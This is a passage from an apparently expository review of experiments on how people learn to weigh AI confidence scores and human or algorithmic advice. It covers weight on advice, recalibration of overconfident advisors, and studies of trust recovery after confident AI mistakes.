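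Most software also shows the AI's score separately from the features that affect its reliability, such as a patient's age. But a radiologist can think of a reason why an AI would do worse on children, whereas nothing about a fever suggests that a runny nose has become more informative. Since meaningful labels often help people learn, users may do better with the X-ray system than Edgell's students did with symptoms.

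### Why this learning is slow

The number of combinations grows quickly as cues are added. If an AI displays five confidence levels and its cases differ on three yes/no features, there are 40 combinations to learn, compared with only 11 values for someone who learns each cue separately.

Each combination also appears less often. In the X-ray example, suppose half of all answers are marked 90% and half 60%, and six in seven patients are adults. By the usual formula for comparing proportions, it takes about 58 cases to show that answers marked 90% are right more often than those marked 60%. It takes about 475, or eight times as many, to show that this difference is smaller for children than for adults. If only one patient in 20 is a child, it takes nearly 1,300.

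The students had enough data, though. Each of the eight combinations of colour, shape and size appeared 50 times in 400 trials, which is ample for telling a cue that is right 90% of the time from a useless one. Their difficulty more likely came from having to notice that size mattered. Size predicts nothing on its own, so anyone who checked the cues one at a time would discard it.

Azuma and Cronbach found that people look for separate rules for different parts of a task. But a radiologist who never thinks of separating adults from children will keep averaging across the two groups, no matter how many outcomes the radiologist sees.

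Looking harder for contexts can also lead a user to find false ones. If a user checks ten irrelevant features to see whether the AI does worse on some cases, there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear to matter at the usual 5% significance level. A user who has few cases and thinks of many features to check could end up with several false rules about when to distrust the AI.

### Telling users where the AI is weak

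Because a developer has thousands of past cases, they can look for an AI's weak spots much more efficiently than a user can. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, tested whether telling users what developers find helps. Their 272 participants judged whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year, using census details such as age, education and working hours. After 10 practice cases they judged 40 more for a possible bonus, with feedback after every case.

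The AI was right on 80% of the cases. The researchers trained a decision tree to predict when it would be wrong. The tree sorted the people in the cases into groups, and one set of participants saw the AI's accuracy for the relevant group beside each prediction, as in "AI accuracy for similar individuals: 82.5%". Other sets saw an ordinary confidence score, a general statement that the AI was 80% accurate, or only its prediction. A control group had no AI.

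| Help received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |
| Prediction and confidence score | 82.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. Each gained just one or two correct answers in 40, and the difference between the two groups could easily have been due to chance.

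Both displays affected when people agreed with the AI. The next table shows the odds of agreement relative to those of people who saw only the prediction, so 2 means twice the odds.

| | Confidence score | Accuracy for similar people |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| AI wrong, number below 80% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| AI wrong, number above 80% | 2.8 | 1.9 |

People used the numbers sensibly, but this made them more likely to accept wrong answers when the number was too high. The researchers had made the number too high on half of the AI's mistakes, so neither display clearly reduced agreement with wrong answers overall. Behzad and colleagues interpret the lower figure of 1.9 as a slight advantage for showing the accuracy for similar people, but its difference from 2.8 wasn't statistically significant.

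For these participants, the displayed accuracy replaced learning the context. The decision tree had 517 nodes, which means 259 groups if every branch splits in two, and nobody could learn the AI's accuracy in 259 groups from 50 cases. But the display didn't explain what made the people in a group similar. Participants could use the number without learning where the AI was weak, and they would have had nothing else to rely on if the number disappeared or became outdated. The tree was also only moderately accurate. When tested on equal numbers of the AI's right and wrong answers, it classified 66% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

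The experiment can't show whether knowing the context adds anything to a confidence score, because no group saw both. The researchers also chose cases where the two numbers were both above 80% or both below it, so the two groups received much the same information.

For the X-ray system, the developer could name the context by putting "less reliable for children" beside the score. The radiologist would no longer have to discover this, but would still have to combine the warning with the score, and people in Edgell's experiments combined cues worst when they were shown as separate items. The developer could instead correct the score before displaying it, so that what used to be 90% for everyone becomes 95% for adults and 60% for children. The score would then mean the same thing for every patient, and the radiologist would have no configural relation to learn.

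### When only the user knows the context

A developer can't correct for something that only the user knows. A shop manager may know about a local festival that isn't in the algorithm's data, like the loan officer who hears that an applicant's employer is about to close. The manager should use this private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm's forecast. It works like a configural indicator, because it shows which of two predictions to believe.

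Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, proposed that people instead tend towards "naïve advice weighting". They average their own prediction with the algorithm's, and give the algorithm the same weight whether or not they know something useful. The table uses invented sales figures to show the effect for a manager who weights the two predictions equally.

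| | Algorithm | Manager alone | Actual sales | Equal weights | Algorithm adjusted only for the festival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week | 100 | 120 | 100 | 110 | 100 |
| Festival week | 100 | 140 | 140 | 120 | 140 |

The manager departs from the algorithm for no good reason in an ordinary week and stays too close to it in the festival week. No fixed weight on the algorithm is right for both weeks, because the best weight is 1 in the ordinary week and 0 in the festival week.

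In the first of three experiments, participants predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's predictions available. As expected, they tended to give the algorithm a constant weight, which increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%. Twenty products are too few for anyone to learn a configural relation from outcomes, so the result describes how people weigh an algorithm early on, and they might do better after a year in the job.

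The second experiment tested feature transparency, which means telling people what information the algorithm uses, even if not how it uses it. This reduced prediction error by 25%. Feature transparency identifies the context indirectly, because someone who knows what the algorithm has taken into account can work out what it has missed. In the third experiment, the researchers steered people away from averaging and towards adjusting the algorithm's prediction only for their private information, as in the last column of the table, and error fell by 34%.

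These experiments used predicted quantities rather than confidence scores, but a score could make the same problem worse. An AI that has no information about the festival may report as much confidence for the festival week as for any other. A manager who gives more weight to confident forecasts would then follow the algorithm most closely when they should overrule it.

Radiologists also seem to have trouble combining what they know with an AI's predictions. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes a working paper by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, who found that radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and didn't allow for the overlap between the two. They conclude that unless these mistakes can be corrected, it is usually better to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI alone than to a radiologist assisted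 by the AI. Radiologists would then not have to learn when to believe the AI, but the AI would decide its cases without any information that only a radiologist had.

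## Experiments on learning which advisor to believe

People who combine their own judgment with an algorithm's prediction are taking advice, which psychologists have studied mostly with human advisors. Advice experiments resemble AI use more than most cue-learning tasks do, because participants usually have their own answer before they receive advice.

In the usual design, which researchers call a judge–advisor system, the participant answers a question, sees one or more pieces of advice and answers again. In many experiments the participant then learns the correct answer before going on to the next question.

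### Weight on advice

The standard measure of how far advice moves a person is the share of the distance to the advice that they cover:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a loan officer predicts that a borrower will repay 60% of a loan, an advisor predicts 80%, and the officer settles on 67%. The officer has moved 7 of the 20 points between the two predictions, so the weight on advice is 0.35. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it.

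The best weight depends on the size of both people's errors. If their errors are independent and average zero, and the officer gives the advice a weight of w, the error variance of the final answer is

(1 − w)² × officer's error variance + w² × advisor's error variance

This is smallest when

w = officer's error variance / (officer's error variance + advisor's error variance)

The table applies the formula to an officer whose errors have a standard deviation of 20 points. The last column shows what happens if the officer gives every advisor a weight of 0.35, which is about the average in the experiments below.

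| Advisor's error | Best weight | Final error with the best weight | Final error with a weight of 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 points | 0.20 | 17.9 points | 19.1 points |
| 20 points | 0.50 | 14.1 points | 14.8 points |
| 10 points | 0.80 | 8.9 points | 13.5 points |

A fixed weight of 0.35 adds little error when the advisor is poor or about as good as the officer. But with the best advisor, the officer's error is 13.5 points, when copying the advisor would have given 10.

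If the officer's errors have a correlation of 0.50 with the best advisor's, the best weight on the advice rises from 0.80 to 1, because the officer's own estimate no longer makes the combined estimate more accurate.

### Advisors with more or less experience

Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking advice*, trained people to a low, medium or high level on a judgment task, then tested them with advice but without feedback. Everyone took more advice from advisors more experienced than themselves, and the amount depended on the difference in experience. Even experienced people took some advice from novices, which Harvey and Fischer attributed to a reluctance to reject help completely. Taking that advice may have been reasonable, because in the table above an advisor whose errors are twice as large as the officer's still deserves a weight of 0.20.

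According to *Taking advice*, experienced people took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments, apparently to share responsibility when an error would be serious. This is harder to explain by accuracy, because the best weight to give advice doesn't depend on what is at stake. If AI users behave the same way, a high weight on an AI's advice in a risky case may be a poor measure of how accurate they think it is.

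People may also be better at assessing advice than at using it. Harvey and colleagues (2000), in *Using advice and assessing its quality*, had people make judgments using advice from four sources and estimate how likely each piece of advice was to be correct. Combining the advice according to those estimates gave better answers than people's own judgments.

In Yaniv's *Receiving other people’s advice* (2004), people gave their own opinion more weight than the advisor's, and more knowledgeable people discounted advice more. People also gave advice less weight the further it was from their first answer, although distance shouldn't matter under the simple formula. A person who isn't sure the advisor is competent could reasonably treat a very distant answer as a sign of a mistake, but this habit would also lead AI users to discount advice most when it could correct their largest errors. Advice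 still made Yaniv's participants significantly more accurate, though less than it could have.

### Seven artificial advisors

*Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026) measured how close people come to giving advice the best weight after plenty of feedback, in two experiments with 89 people. On each trial, participants watched moving dots for half a second, marked the direction they thought the dots were moving, and stated how likely they were to be within 10 degrees of the truth. They then saw an artificial advisor's answer and confidence, gave a final answer, and learned the correct direction.

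Each participant completed 54 trials with each of seven advisors, which the researchers built from the participant's own results. One advisor matched the participant in accuracy, average confidence and how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Another was 20 percentage points more accurate than the participant, and a third was 20 points less accurate. Two more were as accurate as the participant, but one was 20 points more confident and the other 20 points less. For the last two, confidence predicted accuracy well in one (a correlation of 0.7) and not at all in the other.

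In the first experiment, participants had to learn about each advisor from outcomes. Advice raised their accuracy from 42% to 51% on average, but they gave it a mean weight of only 0.36. The advisors were on average as accurate as the participants, so a weight of about 0.5 would have been reasonable.

Zonca and colleagues also used a Bayesian model with the same information as the participant to calculate the best answer on every trial. Participants fell furthest short of the model with the best advisors, which fits the table of loan-officer errors. The more accurate advisor raised participants' accuracy by 16 points, but they were still 6 points below the advisor and 12 below the model. With the less accurate advisor, they did about as well as the model.

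The next table compares how much participants and the model changed the weight on advice when the advisor exceeded the participant by 20 points on a given measure. The figures are approximate and come from the study's regression coefficients.

| Advisor 20 points higher in | Change in participants' weight | Change in the model's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over the block | +0.06 | +0.17 |
| Average confidence over the block | +0.06 | +0.03 |
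| Confidence on this trial, relative to each one's average | +0.10 | +0.14 |

Participants gave more weight to more accurate advisors, but adjusted only about a third as much as the model did. They gave just as much extra weight to advisors who were merely more confident on average. Their use of confidence on individual trials was closer to the model's, and most of the remaining gap came from giving too little weight to the advisor's confidence rather than to their own.

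Participants quickly settled on how much to use each advisor, by about the end of the first third of the block (18 trials). Someone who knew that their own accuracy was 46% would need about 47 right-or-wrong outcomes to detect reliably that an advisor was 20 points better. Participants also saw how many degrees each answer was off, which is more informative, but they may still have settled before they knew enough. At the end of the block, they rated the more accurate advisor only 10 points above themselves, and they couldn't reliably tell the advisor with informative confidence from the one with uninformative confidence.

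The second experiment removed this uncertainty. Before each block, a screen showed the participant's and the advisor's accuracy and average confidence, along with a graph of how well each one's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Overall, participants' weights were no closer to the best ones than in the first experiment, although participants made slightly better use of differences in confidence on individual trials. The mean weight was 0.35, and with the more accurate advisor, participants still fell 10 points short of the model.

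Ignorance about the advisors therefore can't be the main problem. Zonca and colleagues attribute the shortfall to two errors. People favour their own answer and confidence by default, and they have trouble applying what they know about an advisor in general to a particular case. The second error resembles people's tendency to flatten the weights they give plain cues.

The Bayesian model is a demanding standard because it assumes perfect memory of every outcome and effortless calculation. But some participants benefited much more from the advice than others. The third of participants who used it best gained 13 points on average, while the third who used it worst gained no more than 2 points from most advisors and lost 4 with the least accurate one.

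Here too, people who give advice the same average weight can use it differently. Someone who adopts the advice outright on 36% of trials and ignores it on the rest has the same average as someone who moves 36% of the way toward it on every trial.

### Taking an advisor's confidence at face value

People generally follow confident advisors more. In *Neural correlates of Bayesian social belief updating in the medial prefrontal cortex*, participants gave another person's estimate an average weight of 0.34. The weight rose with that person's confidence, especially when participants were uncertain themselves. Giving confident advisors more weight is sensible if confidence predicts accuracy in the same way for everyone, but advisors differ in how freely they express confidence. If one advisor overstates their chance of being right by 15 points and another is calibrated, advice the second gives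 with 75% confidence is more likely to be right than advice the first gives with 85%. To see this, a person has to work out how often each advisor is right at each level of stated confidence.

In *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers*, Stanciu and Fiser (2022) had 60 participants watch two advisors guess 120 times which of two pictures showed a certain kind of alien. The advisors marked their confidence on a sliding scale, and the correct answer then appeared. Every 30 trials, participants saw how many answers each advisor had got right and how confident each had been on average.

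Participants then made 60 bets without seeing the pictures or receiving further feedback. The two advisors always disagreed, and participants could only compare the advisors' answers and confidence. Everyone did the whole task twice, with a different pair of advisors each time.

The researchers estimated the difference in stated confidence at which people were equally likely to choose either advisor. The table shows this difference, in points, as the extra credit people gave one advisor over the other.

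| Pair of advisors | Extra credit if people recalibrate | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0 | 0 |
| Equally confident, one more accurate | 15 points to the more accurate | 13 points |
| Equally accurate, one underconfident | 15 points to the underconfident | 4 points to the other |
| Equally accurate, one overconfident | 15 points to the calibrated | 0 |

The last three pairs call for the same 15-point adjustment. Participants made nearly all of it when one advisor was more accurate, so they had understood the task and learned from what they saw. When the advisors differed only in how confident they sounded, participants didn't make the adjustment, and with the underconfident advisor they moved slightly in the wrong direction. They seem to have trusted an advisor more for a better overall record, without considering how often that advisor was right when "fairly sure."

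This can't be because participants were defending their own answers, since they had none. The scale may have contributed, since its ends had only verbal labels, such as "Definitely right". With percentages, participants could more easily have compared an advisor's average confidence with the advisor's accuracy. Choices also varied widely with the overconfident advisor, so some participants may have recalibrated while others preferred the advisor who sounded surer. Stanciu and Fiser call for a replication with larger differences.

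Participants in Zonca and colleagues' first experiment, who received feedback throughout, partly recalibrated. By the study's coefficients, when an advisor was on average 20 points more confident than the participant but no more accurate, participants treated about 11 of those points as genuine. If AI users did the same, an overconfident system would keep about half the influence it gained from its exaggerated scores, even after users had seen dozens of outcomes.

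An inaccurate advisor who sounds confident might keep all their influence if people never see the outcomes. In *Cheap Talk and Credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) found that people gave confident but inaccurate advisors low credibility ratings once they knew the advisors' accuracy. But when that information was missing or costly, people followed confident advisors whether or not they were accurate.

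### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

Users of an AI may never learn whether most of its answers were right. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2020) proposes that people in this position judge an advisor by how often the advisor agrees with them, and give agreement more weight when they are sure of their own answer.

This can work if the person and the advisor make independent errors. On a question with two possible answers, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

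agreement = person's accuracy × advisor's accuracy + (1 − person's accuracy) × (1 − advisor's accuracy)

A person who is right 70% of the time will agree with an 80% accurate advisor on 62% of questions, and with a 60% accurate advisor on 54%. A 20-point difference in accuracy therefore becomes an 8-point difference in agreement. By the earlier formula for comparing two proportions, a person who sees only agreement needs about 590 answers from each advisor to tell which is better, compared with 79 if the person learns the correct answer every time.

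Confidence helps because agreement is informative only when the person is likely to be right. Suppose the 70% is an average of easy questions, which the person gets right 90% of the time, and an equal number of hard ones, on which they are guessing. On the easy questions, the person agrees with the two advisors 74% and 58% of the time. A person who ignored the hard questions would need about 135 easy ones per advisor, or 270 questions per advisor including the hard ones. That is less than half as many as they would need if they gave every question equal weight.

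Pescetelli and Yeung tested the idea in three experiments. In the first, 46 people judged which of two boxes held more dots, and saw advice from each of four advisors about 100 times. Two advisors were right 80% of the time and two 60%. In each pair, one advisor was always right when saying "I'm sure", while the other's certainty was unrelated to accuracy. Half the participants learned after each trial whether their final answer was wrong.

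Accurate advisors influenced people more than inaccurate ones did, and advisors whose certainty was informative influenced people more than those whose certainty was not. Both effects also appeared in the group without feedback. The groups did not differ significantly, but with 23 people in each, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. An average over 23 people can also show a preference that few of them could have justified from 100 trials.

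In the second experiment, another 46 people had advisors whose accuracy and agreement varied separately. An advisor who was right 60% of the time might agree with the participant on 80% of trials by making the same mistakes. Without feedback, people rated the agreeing advisors as more competent and rated accurate advisors no higher than inaccurate ones, though accuracy had a small effect on how far the advice moved them. With feedback, accuracy mattered most, but among equally accurate advisors, people still gave higher ratings to those who agreed with them more often, and followed their advice more.

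The third experiment compared three advisors with the same accuracy and overall rate of agreement. One agreed more often when the participant was confident, one when the participant was unsure, and one equally often in both cases. People without feedback trusted the first advisor most, as the theory predicts, although the difference from the second wasn't statistically significant. People with feedback rated the second advisor highest. It was more useful to them because it confirmed or corrected their answers when they needed help.

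When users get no feedback, mistakes they share with an AI can mislead them, because each one makes the AI look more reliable. Agreement can also make users too sure of their own answer, as double counting does. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* found that, in some circumstances, advice that agreed with people's first opinion worsened their overconfidence.

### From advisors to AI scores

A person learning plain cues usually has no opinion until the cues appear, whereas someone taking advice has already given an answer and tends to favour it. The same is probably true of AI users who form a view first. Zonca and colleagues' participants knew their advisors were artificial, and gave them about as much weight as people in the belief-updating study gave a human peer. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people discount advice even when it doesn't come from a human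 rival. Users who see the AI's recommendation immediately have no earlier answer to defend, so they might give the recommendation more weight.

People's judgments of advice can also depend on what kind of source they think it comes from. In *Neural activity tracking identity and confidence in social information*, participants judged sources that differed only in whether the experimenters presented them as social or non-social. Their uncertainty about a source's accuracy affected their judgments differently in the two cases. People might treat an AI more like an advisor when it writes in sentences and says "I'm fairly sure" than when it shows a bare percentage, which they might treat more like an instrument reading. The experiment didn't compare these two displays.

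Judging an advisor by agreement should carry over to AI most directly, because it requires only that the user has an opinion and sees the AI's answer. But a novice who is right half the time on yes/no questions will agree equally often with a good AI and a poor one, if the novice's errors are independent of the AI's. Such users can't learn from agreement which AI to trust, so feedback matters most for them.

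The failure to recalibrate may be easier to avoid with an AI than with a person. A human advisor can exaggerate their confidence to persuade, and *Trust is a two way street* cites evidence that people infer accuracy from confidence even when advisors do this. If a developer rescales an AI's scores before users see them, users have no exaggeration to discount. But the second experiment by Zonca and colleagues suggests that many would still give the corrected score too little weight against their own opinion.

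## Experiments on learning from AI confidence scores

People learn which advisor is accurate more easily than they learn how well an advisor's confidence predicts accuracy. Researchers have tested whether this is also true of AI advisors by showing people an AI's confidence over many trials and telling them each time whether the AI was right.

Earlier studies examined how people react to a confidence score rather than how they learn about it. Li and Steyvers cite Zhang and colleagues (2020) and Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) as finding that people often treat the score as a direct sign of reliability, trusting the AI when the score is high and rejecting its answer when it is low. According to *The Belief Update Gate*, Zhang's team also found that confidence scores can help people trust an AI about as much as it deserves, but that this doesn't guarantee the person and the AI will perform better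 together.

### Four AIs that were right half the time

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers randomly assigned each of 200 participants to judge the answers of one of four AIs over 50 trials. All four AIs were right half the time, and their confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones equally well. The AIs differed only in which scores they gave.

| AI | Typical score when right | Typical score when wrong | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Trials 41–50 |
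|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for overconfidence and underconfidence, and ended up as accurate as the standard group. With the overconfident AI, they accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten trials. In the last ten, they accepted 19% of its wrong answers and 92% of its right ones. The reversed group started below chance because they took higher confidence to mean the AI was more likely to be right.

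### Learning the cut-off and the slope

Because Li and Steyvers generated the scores from known distributions, we can compare what people learned with what they should have learned. On the log-odds scale, each AI's scores for right and wrong answers followed two bell curves, with means 2 apart and a standard deviation of 0.5. In that case, the log odds that an answer is right rise in a straight line with the log odds of the score, and the slope of the line is

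difference between the means / variance = 2 / 0.25 = 8

The ideal confidence sensitivity was therefore 8, or −8 for the reversed AI. The ideal cut-off, the score at which an answer is equally likely to be right or wrong, was halfway between the two means.

The next table gives the baseline trust and sensitivity that Li and Steyvers estimated with their log-odds model. The cut-offs were calculated for this report from these estimates and the distributions, rather than taken from the paper. Li and Steyvers give the best cut-off for the overconfident AI as 75%, not 73%, but the two are equivalent when the screen shows scores to the nearest 10%.

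| AI | Trust at trial 1 | Trust at trial 50 | Sensitivity at trial 50 | Learned cut-off | Best cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.61 | 0.27 | 2.7 to 2.9 | 48% | 50% |
| Overconfident | 0.62 | −1.9 | 2.7 to 2.9 | 66% | 73% |
| Underconfident | 0.57 | 2.5 | 2.7 to 2.9 | 29% | 27% |
| Reversed | 0.60 | 0.45 | −1.2 | 59% | 50% |

In the first three groups, sensitivity rose from between 0.45 and 0.65 to almost 3, about a third of the ideal. The cut-offs were much closer to the ideal, so people had learned roughly where the line between right and wrong answers lay, but not how sharp it was.

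The overconfident AI is the best test of whether people learn the cut-off. At the average starting values, people's cut-off was about 30%, which was already nearly right for the underconfident AI. That group's baseline trust rose a lot, but their sensitivity rose too, so their cut-off hardly moved. They mainly became more decisive on either side of it. The overconfident group needed to raise their cut-off by more than 40 points, and they made most of that change.

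The table below shows what this meant at individual scores for the overconfident AI, using the average starting values for all participants and a final sensitivity of 2.8. The last column allows for rounding.

| Displayed score | Perceived accuracy at the start | Perceived accuracy at trial 50 | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 13% | 0% |
| 60% | 71% | 32% | 1% |
| 70% | 77% | 62% | 26% |
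| 80% | 83% | 88% | 95% |
| 90% | 89% | 99% | 100% |

At trial 50, people's learned cut-off of 66% put only one score on the wrong side, 70%, which appeared on about 6% of trials. Always applying that cut-off would have meant judging about 94% of answers correctly, compared with 97% for the best cut-off. The group judged 87% correctly, so the misplaced cut-off accounts for about 3 points of the shortfall and the shallow slope for about 7. In the standard group, the cut-off was almost exactly right, and the slope accounts for nearly the whole gap between 86% and 97%.

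Inconsistent choices also lower the estimated slope, so this doesn't necessarily mean that people's beliefs were too flat. If a person is certain that an answer marked 80% is right but responds carelessly on one trial in eight, the model will estimate their belief at about 88%. Only a direct question, such as "How likely is this answer to be right?", could distinguish between the two explanations. Inconsistency is plausible because it usually hurt performance more than wrong weights did in the lens-model experiments.

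Some of the shortfall may also come from a few people who learned nothing. Li and Steyvers defined non-learners as participants who got no more than 60% right over the last 20 trials, and fewer than 15% of each of these three groups met that definition. If 12% of a group guessed throughout and everyone else scored 92%, the group would average 87%.

### Which outcomes people learned from

The next table gives the learning rates that Li and Steyvers estimated for the overconfident and underconfident AIs.

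| | Trust, AI right | Trust, AI wrong | Sensitivity, AI right | Sensitivity, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident AI | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Underconfident AI | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.49 |

They take this to mean that people learn most from the most informative outcomes. With an overconfident AI, for example, a confident mistake is good evidence that its scores are too high, and people lowered their trust quickly after such mistakes.

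This interpretation is uncertain. Participants didn't know which AI they had, so they couldn't have chosen a suitable learning rate on the first trial, yet the model keeps each person's rates fixed throughout. The two lowest sensitivity rates, for the overconfident AI's wrong answers and the underconfident AI's right answers, are also hard to estimate. The AIs' scores for those answers centred on 50%, where outcomes barely change sensitivity at any learning rate. The model's predictions matched people's judgments on 75% of trials, which is well above chance but doesn't rule out other accounts of how they learned.

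### When high confidence means a wrong answer

In the reversed group, 44% of participants were non-learners. This high failure rate is surprising, because laboratory studies with plain single cues suggest that a negative relation between cue and outcome mainly slows learning.

Participants had enough evidence to learn that the confidence scale was reversed. Answers with scores above 50% were almost always wrong, and those with scores below 50% were almost always right. Even someone who initially thought a reversed scale was a thousand times less likely than a normal one should have changed their mind after about three typical trials. Scores near the middle of the scale didn't obscure the pattern either, since the AI displayed 50% on only about one trial in twenty.

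Those who learned ended with an average sensitivity of −2.15, nearly as large in magnitude as the 2.7 to 2.9 in the other groups. The non-learners ended at 0.01, so the group average of −1.2 describes neither subgroup. The non-learners had apparently given up the belief that high confidence meant a right answer without adopting the opposite belief, although Li and Steyvers describe them as resistant to changing their initial beliefs. Their average could also be near zero because a few still followed the score in the usual direction and a few had begun to reverse it.

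Learners had much higher learning rates for sensitivity than non-learners (0.14 versus 0.04 after right answers, and 0.50 versus 0.015 after wrong answers). The two groups had similar learning rates for baseline trust, so the non-learners weren't simply ignoring the feedback.

Some non-learners may only have been slow. At their learning rates, the model's equations imply that another 50 trials would bring their sensitivity to about −0.5, making them a little better than chance. Others may never have considered that higher confidence could mean a lower chance of being correct, and would have switched as soon as someone suggested it. An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by giving non-learners either more trials or a hint.

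The 44% figure is approximate because 20 trials are too few to classify people reliably. About 13% of guessers would pass the 60% threshold by luck, and about 23% of people with a true accuracy of 70% would fail it.

### An easy version of the task

These AIs' scores were unusually informative. Their AUC, calculated from the distributions, was about 0.998, compared with 0.74 for the invented systems B and C in the earlier table. A perfect learner would need only a few trials to see that confidence mattered with these AIs, but about 34 with system B.

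People had far more trials than a perfect learner would need, yet still misjudged one answer in eight at the end. If they needed a similar excess of trials with an ordinary AI, learning what its scores mean could take hundreds or thousands of cases. That is only a guess, because the bonus was one cent for each correct judgment, and people may have had no reason to be more careful once they were doing well.

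Feedback was also immediate, and the experiment lasted about nine minutes, so it can't show whether people would remember the next day what they had learned, or whether they could learn from outcomes that arrive weeks later. This was also one-cue learning, though participants may not have known that the dots were an irrelevant cue. Anyone who relied on an impression of the dots would have used the score less consistently.

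### A few confident mistakes

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, tested what happens when a useful confidence score suddenly becomes unreliable. Participants saw 60 answers from a simulated AI, each with a confidence score. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment and then learned whether the AI was right. The questions had fictional premises, so the score was again nearly the only cue.

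Normally the AI was right 70% of the time, with confidence scores of 45% to 85% for right answers and 20% to 55% for wrong ones. After the first ten trials, some participants saw a run of wrong answers with scores of 70% to 100%. The AI then went back to normal. The table shows how the number of these confident mistakes affected later trials.

| Confident mistakes | Winnings from trial 19 on | Average bet after trial 40 | Correct judgments after trial 40 |
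|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 207 cents | 6.8 cents | 92% |
| 1 | 188 cents | 6.4 cents | 88% |
| 3 | 193 cents | 5.9 cents | 82% |
| 5 | 158 cents | 5.3 cents | 90% |
| 7 | 147 cents | 5.5 cents | 86% |
| 9 | 118 cents | 5.8 cents | 84% |

People who had seen five confident mistakes could eventually tell right answers from wrong ones almost as well as those who had seen none. But they still bet less, so their caution cost them money. Someone who only wanted to maximise expected winnings would bet the full 10 cents whenever they thought their judgment was more likely to be right than wrong.

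Dhuliawala and colleagues conclude that trust recovers very slowly, but someone keeping count of how often the AI was right would also recover slowly. For participants who saw five confident mistakes, answers scored 70% or higher had been right only about a third of the time by trial 15, about 65% by trial 40, and about 74% by the end of the experiment, compared with 100% for participants who saw no such mistakes. Participants also couldn't know that the AI's run of confident mistakes was over, so some of their caution was reasonable.

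Five correct answers with confidence scores of only 10% to 40% did less harm than five confident mistakes. Participants' winnings rose by 4.2 cents a trial after the low-confidence correct answers, compared with 4.0 cents after the confident mistakes and 5.2 cents with neither. The difference in winnings between the two faults is small, but bets also fell less after the low-confidence correct answers.

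Dhuliawala and colleagues also mixed trivia and mathematics questions and made the AI confidently wrong on only one type. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected type and by 0.53 cents on the other. People therefore distinguished between the two types to some extent, but they extended much of their distrust to the type on which the AI had not been confidently wrong.

### Telling people that the scores are wrong

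In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, a separate team, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), studied people who could also judge the evidence themselves. Participants decided whether photographs came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People could do this correctly about 65% of the time without help. Participants answered once alone and again after seeing the AI's answer and confidence.

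The AI was right 70% of the time for every participant, but its average confidence was 60% for some, 70% for others and 80% for the rest. Individual scores stayed within 15 points of that average. After 10 practice photographs, participants said whether they thought the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, then judged 30 more without feedback.

In the first experiment, 126 participants practised without feedback. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised the problem. Most thought the scores were about right.

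In the second experiment, another 126 people were told beforehand whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and they received feedback during practice. Recognition rose to 76% for the underconfident AI and 74% for the overconfident one.

Participants who reported the miscalibration must have relied mostly on the statement, because they saw only 10 cases. By the earlier formula for checking a score against its literal meaning, it takes about 137 cases to detect that answers marked 80% are right only 70% of the time. The experiment therefore shows that about a quarter of participants failed to report miscalibration even after being told about it, but it doesn't show that people can detect miscalibration from feedback.

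Knowing about the problem didn't improve people's decisions much, as the next table shows. "Support" means the statement and the feedback together.

| AI's average confidence | Advice adopted, no support | Advice adopted, support | Accuracy gain, no support | Accuracy gain, support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 45% | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% | 57% | 59% | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
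| 80% | 70% | 46% | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

Among people with the overconfident AI, the rate of adopting its advice fell from 70% to 46%, well below the 59% among people with the calibrated AI. If they had only subtracted 10 points from each score, they should have adopted advice about as often as the calibrated group. They accepted fewer wrong answers but rejected more right ones, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

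People told that the AI was underconfident should have trusted its answers more than its scores suggested. But they adopted its advice only slightly more often, and the difference could easily be due to chance. They also rated the AI's predictions as less trustworthy than people in the first experiment had. Apparently they took any fault in the scores as a sign of a poor AI. A notice that an AI tends to understate its confidence could therefore have the opposite of its intended effect.

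Li and colleagues define calibration by comparing average confidence with average accuracy. Even system D in the earlier table would meet this standard, although its scores are useless. The results therefore apply to scores that are too high or too low on average, and don't show how well people learn which scores go with right answers.

### Beliefs that don't change

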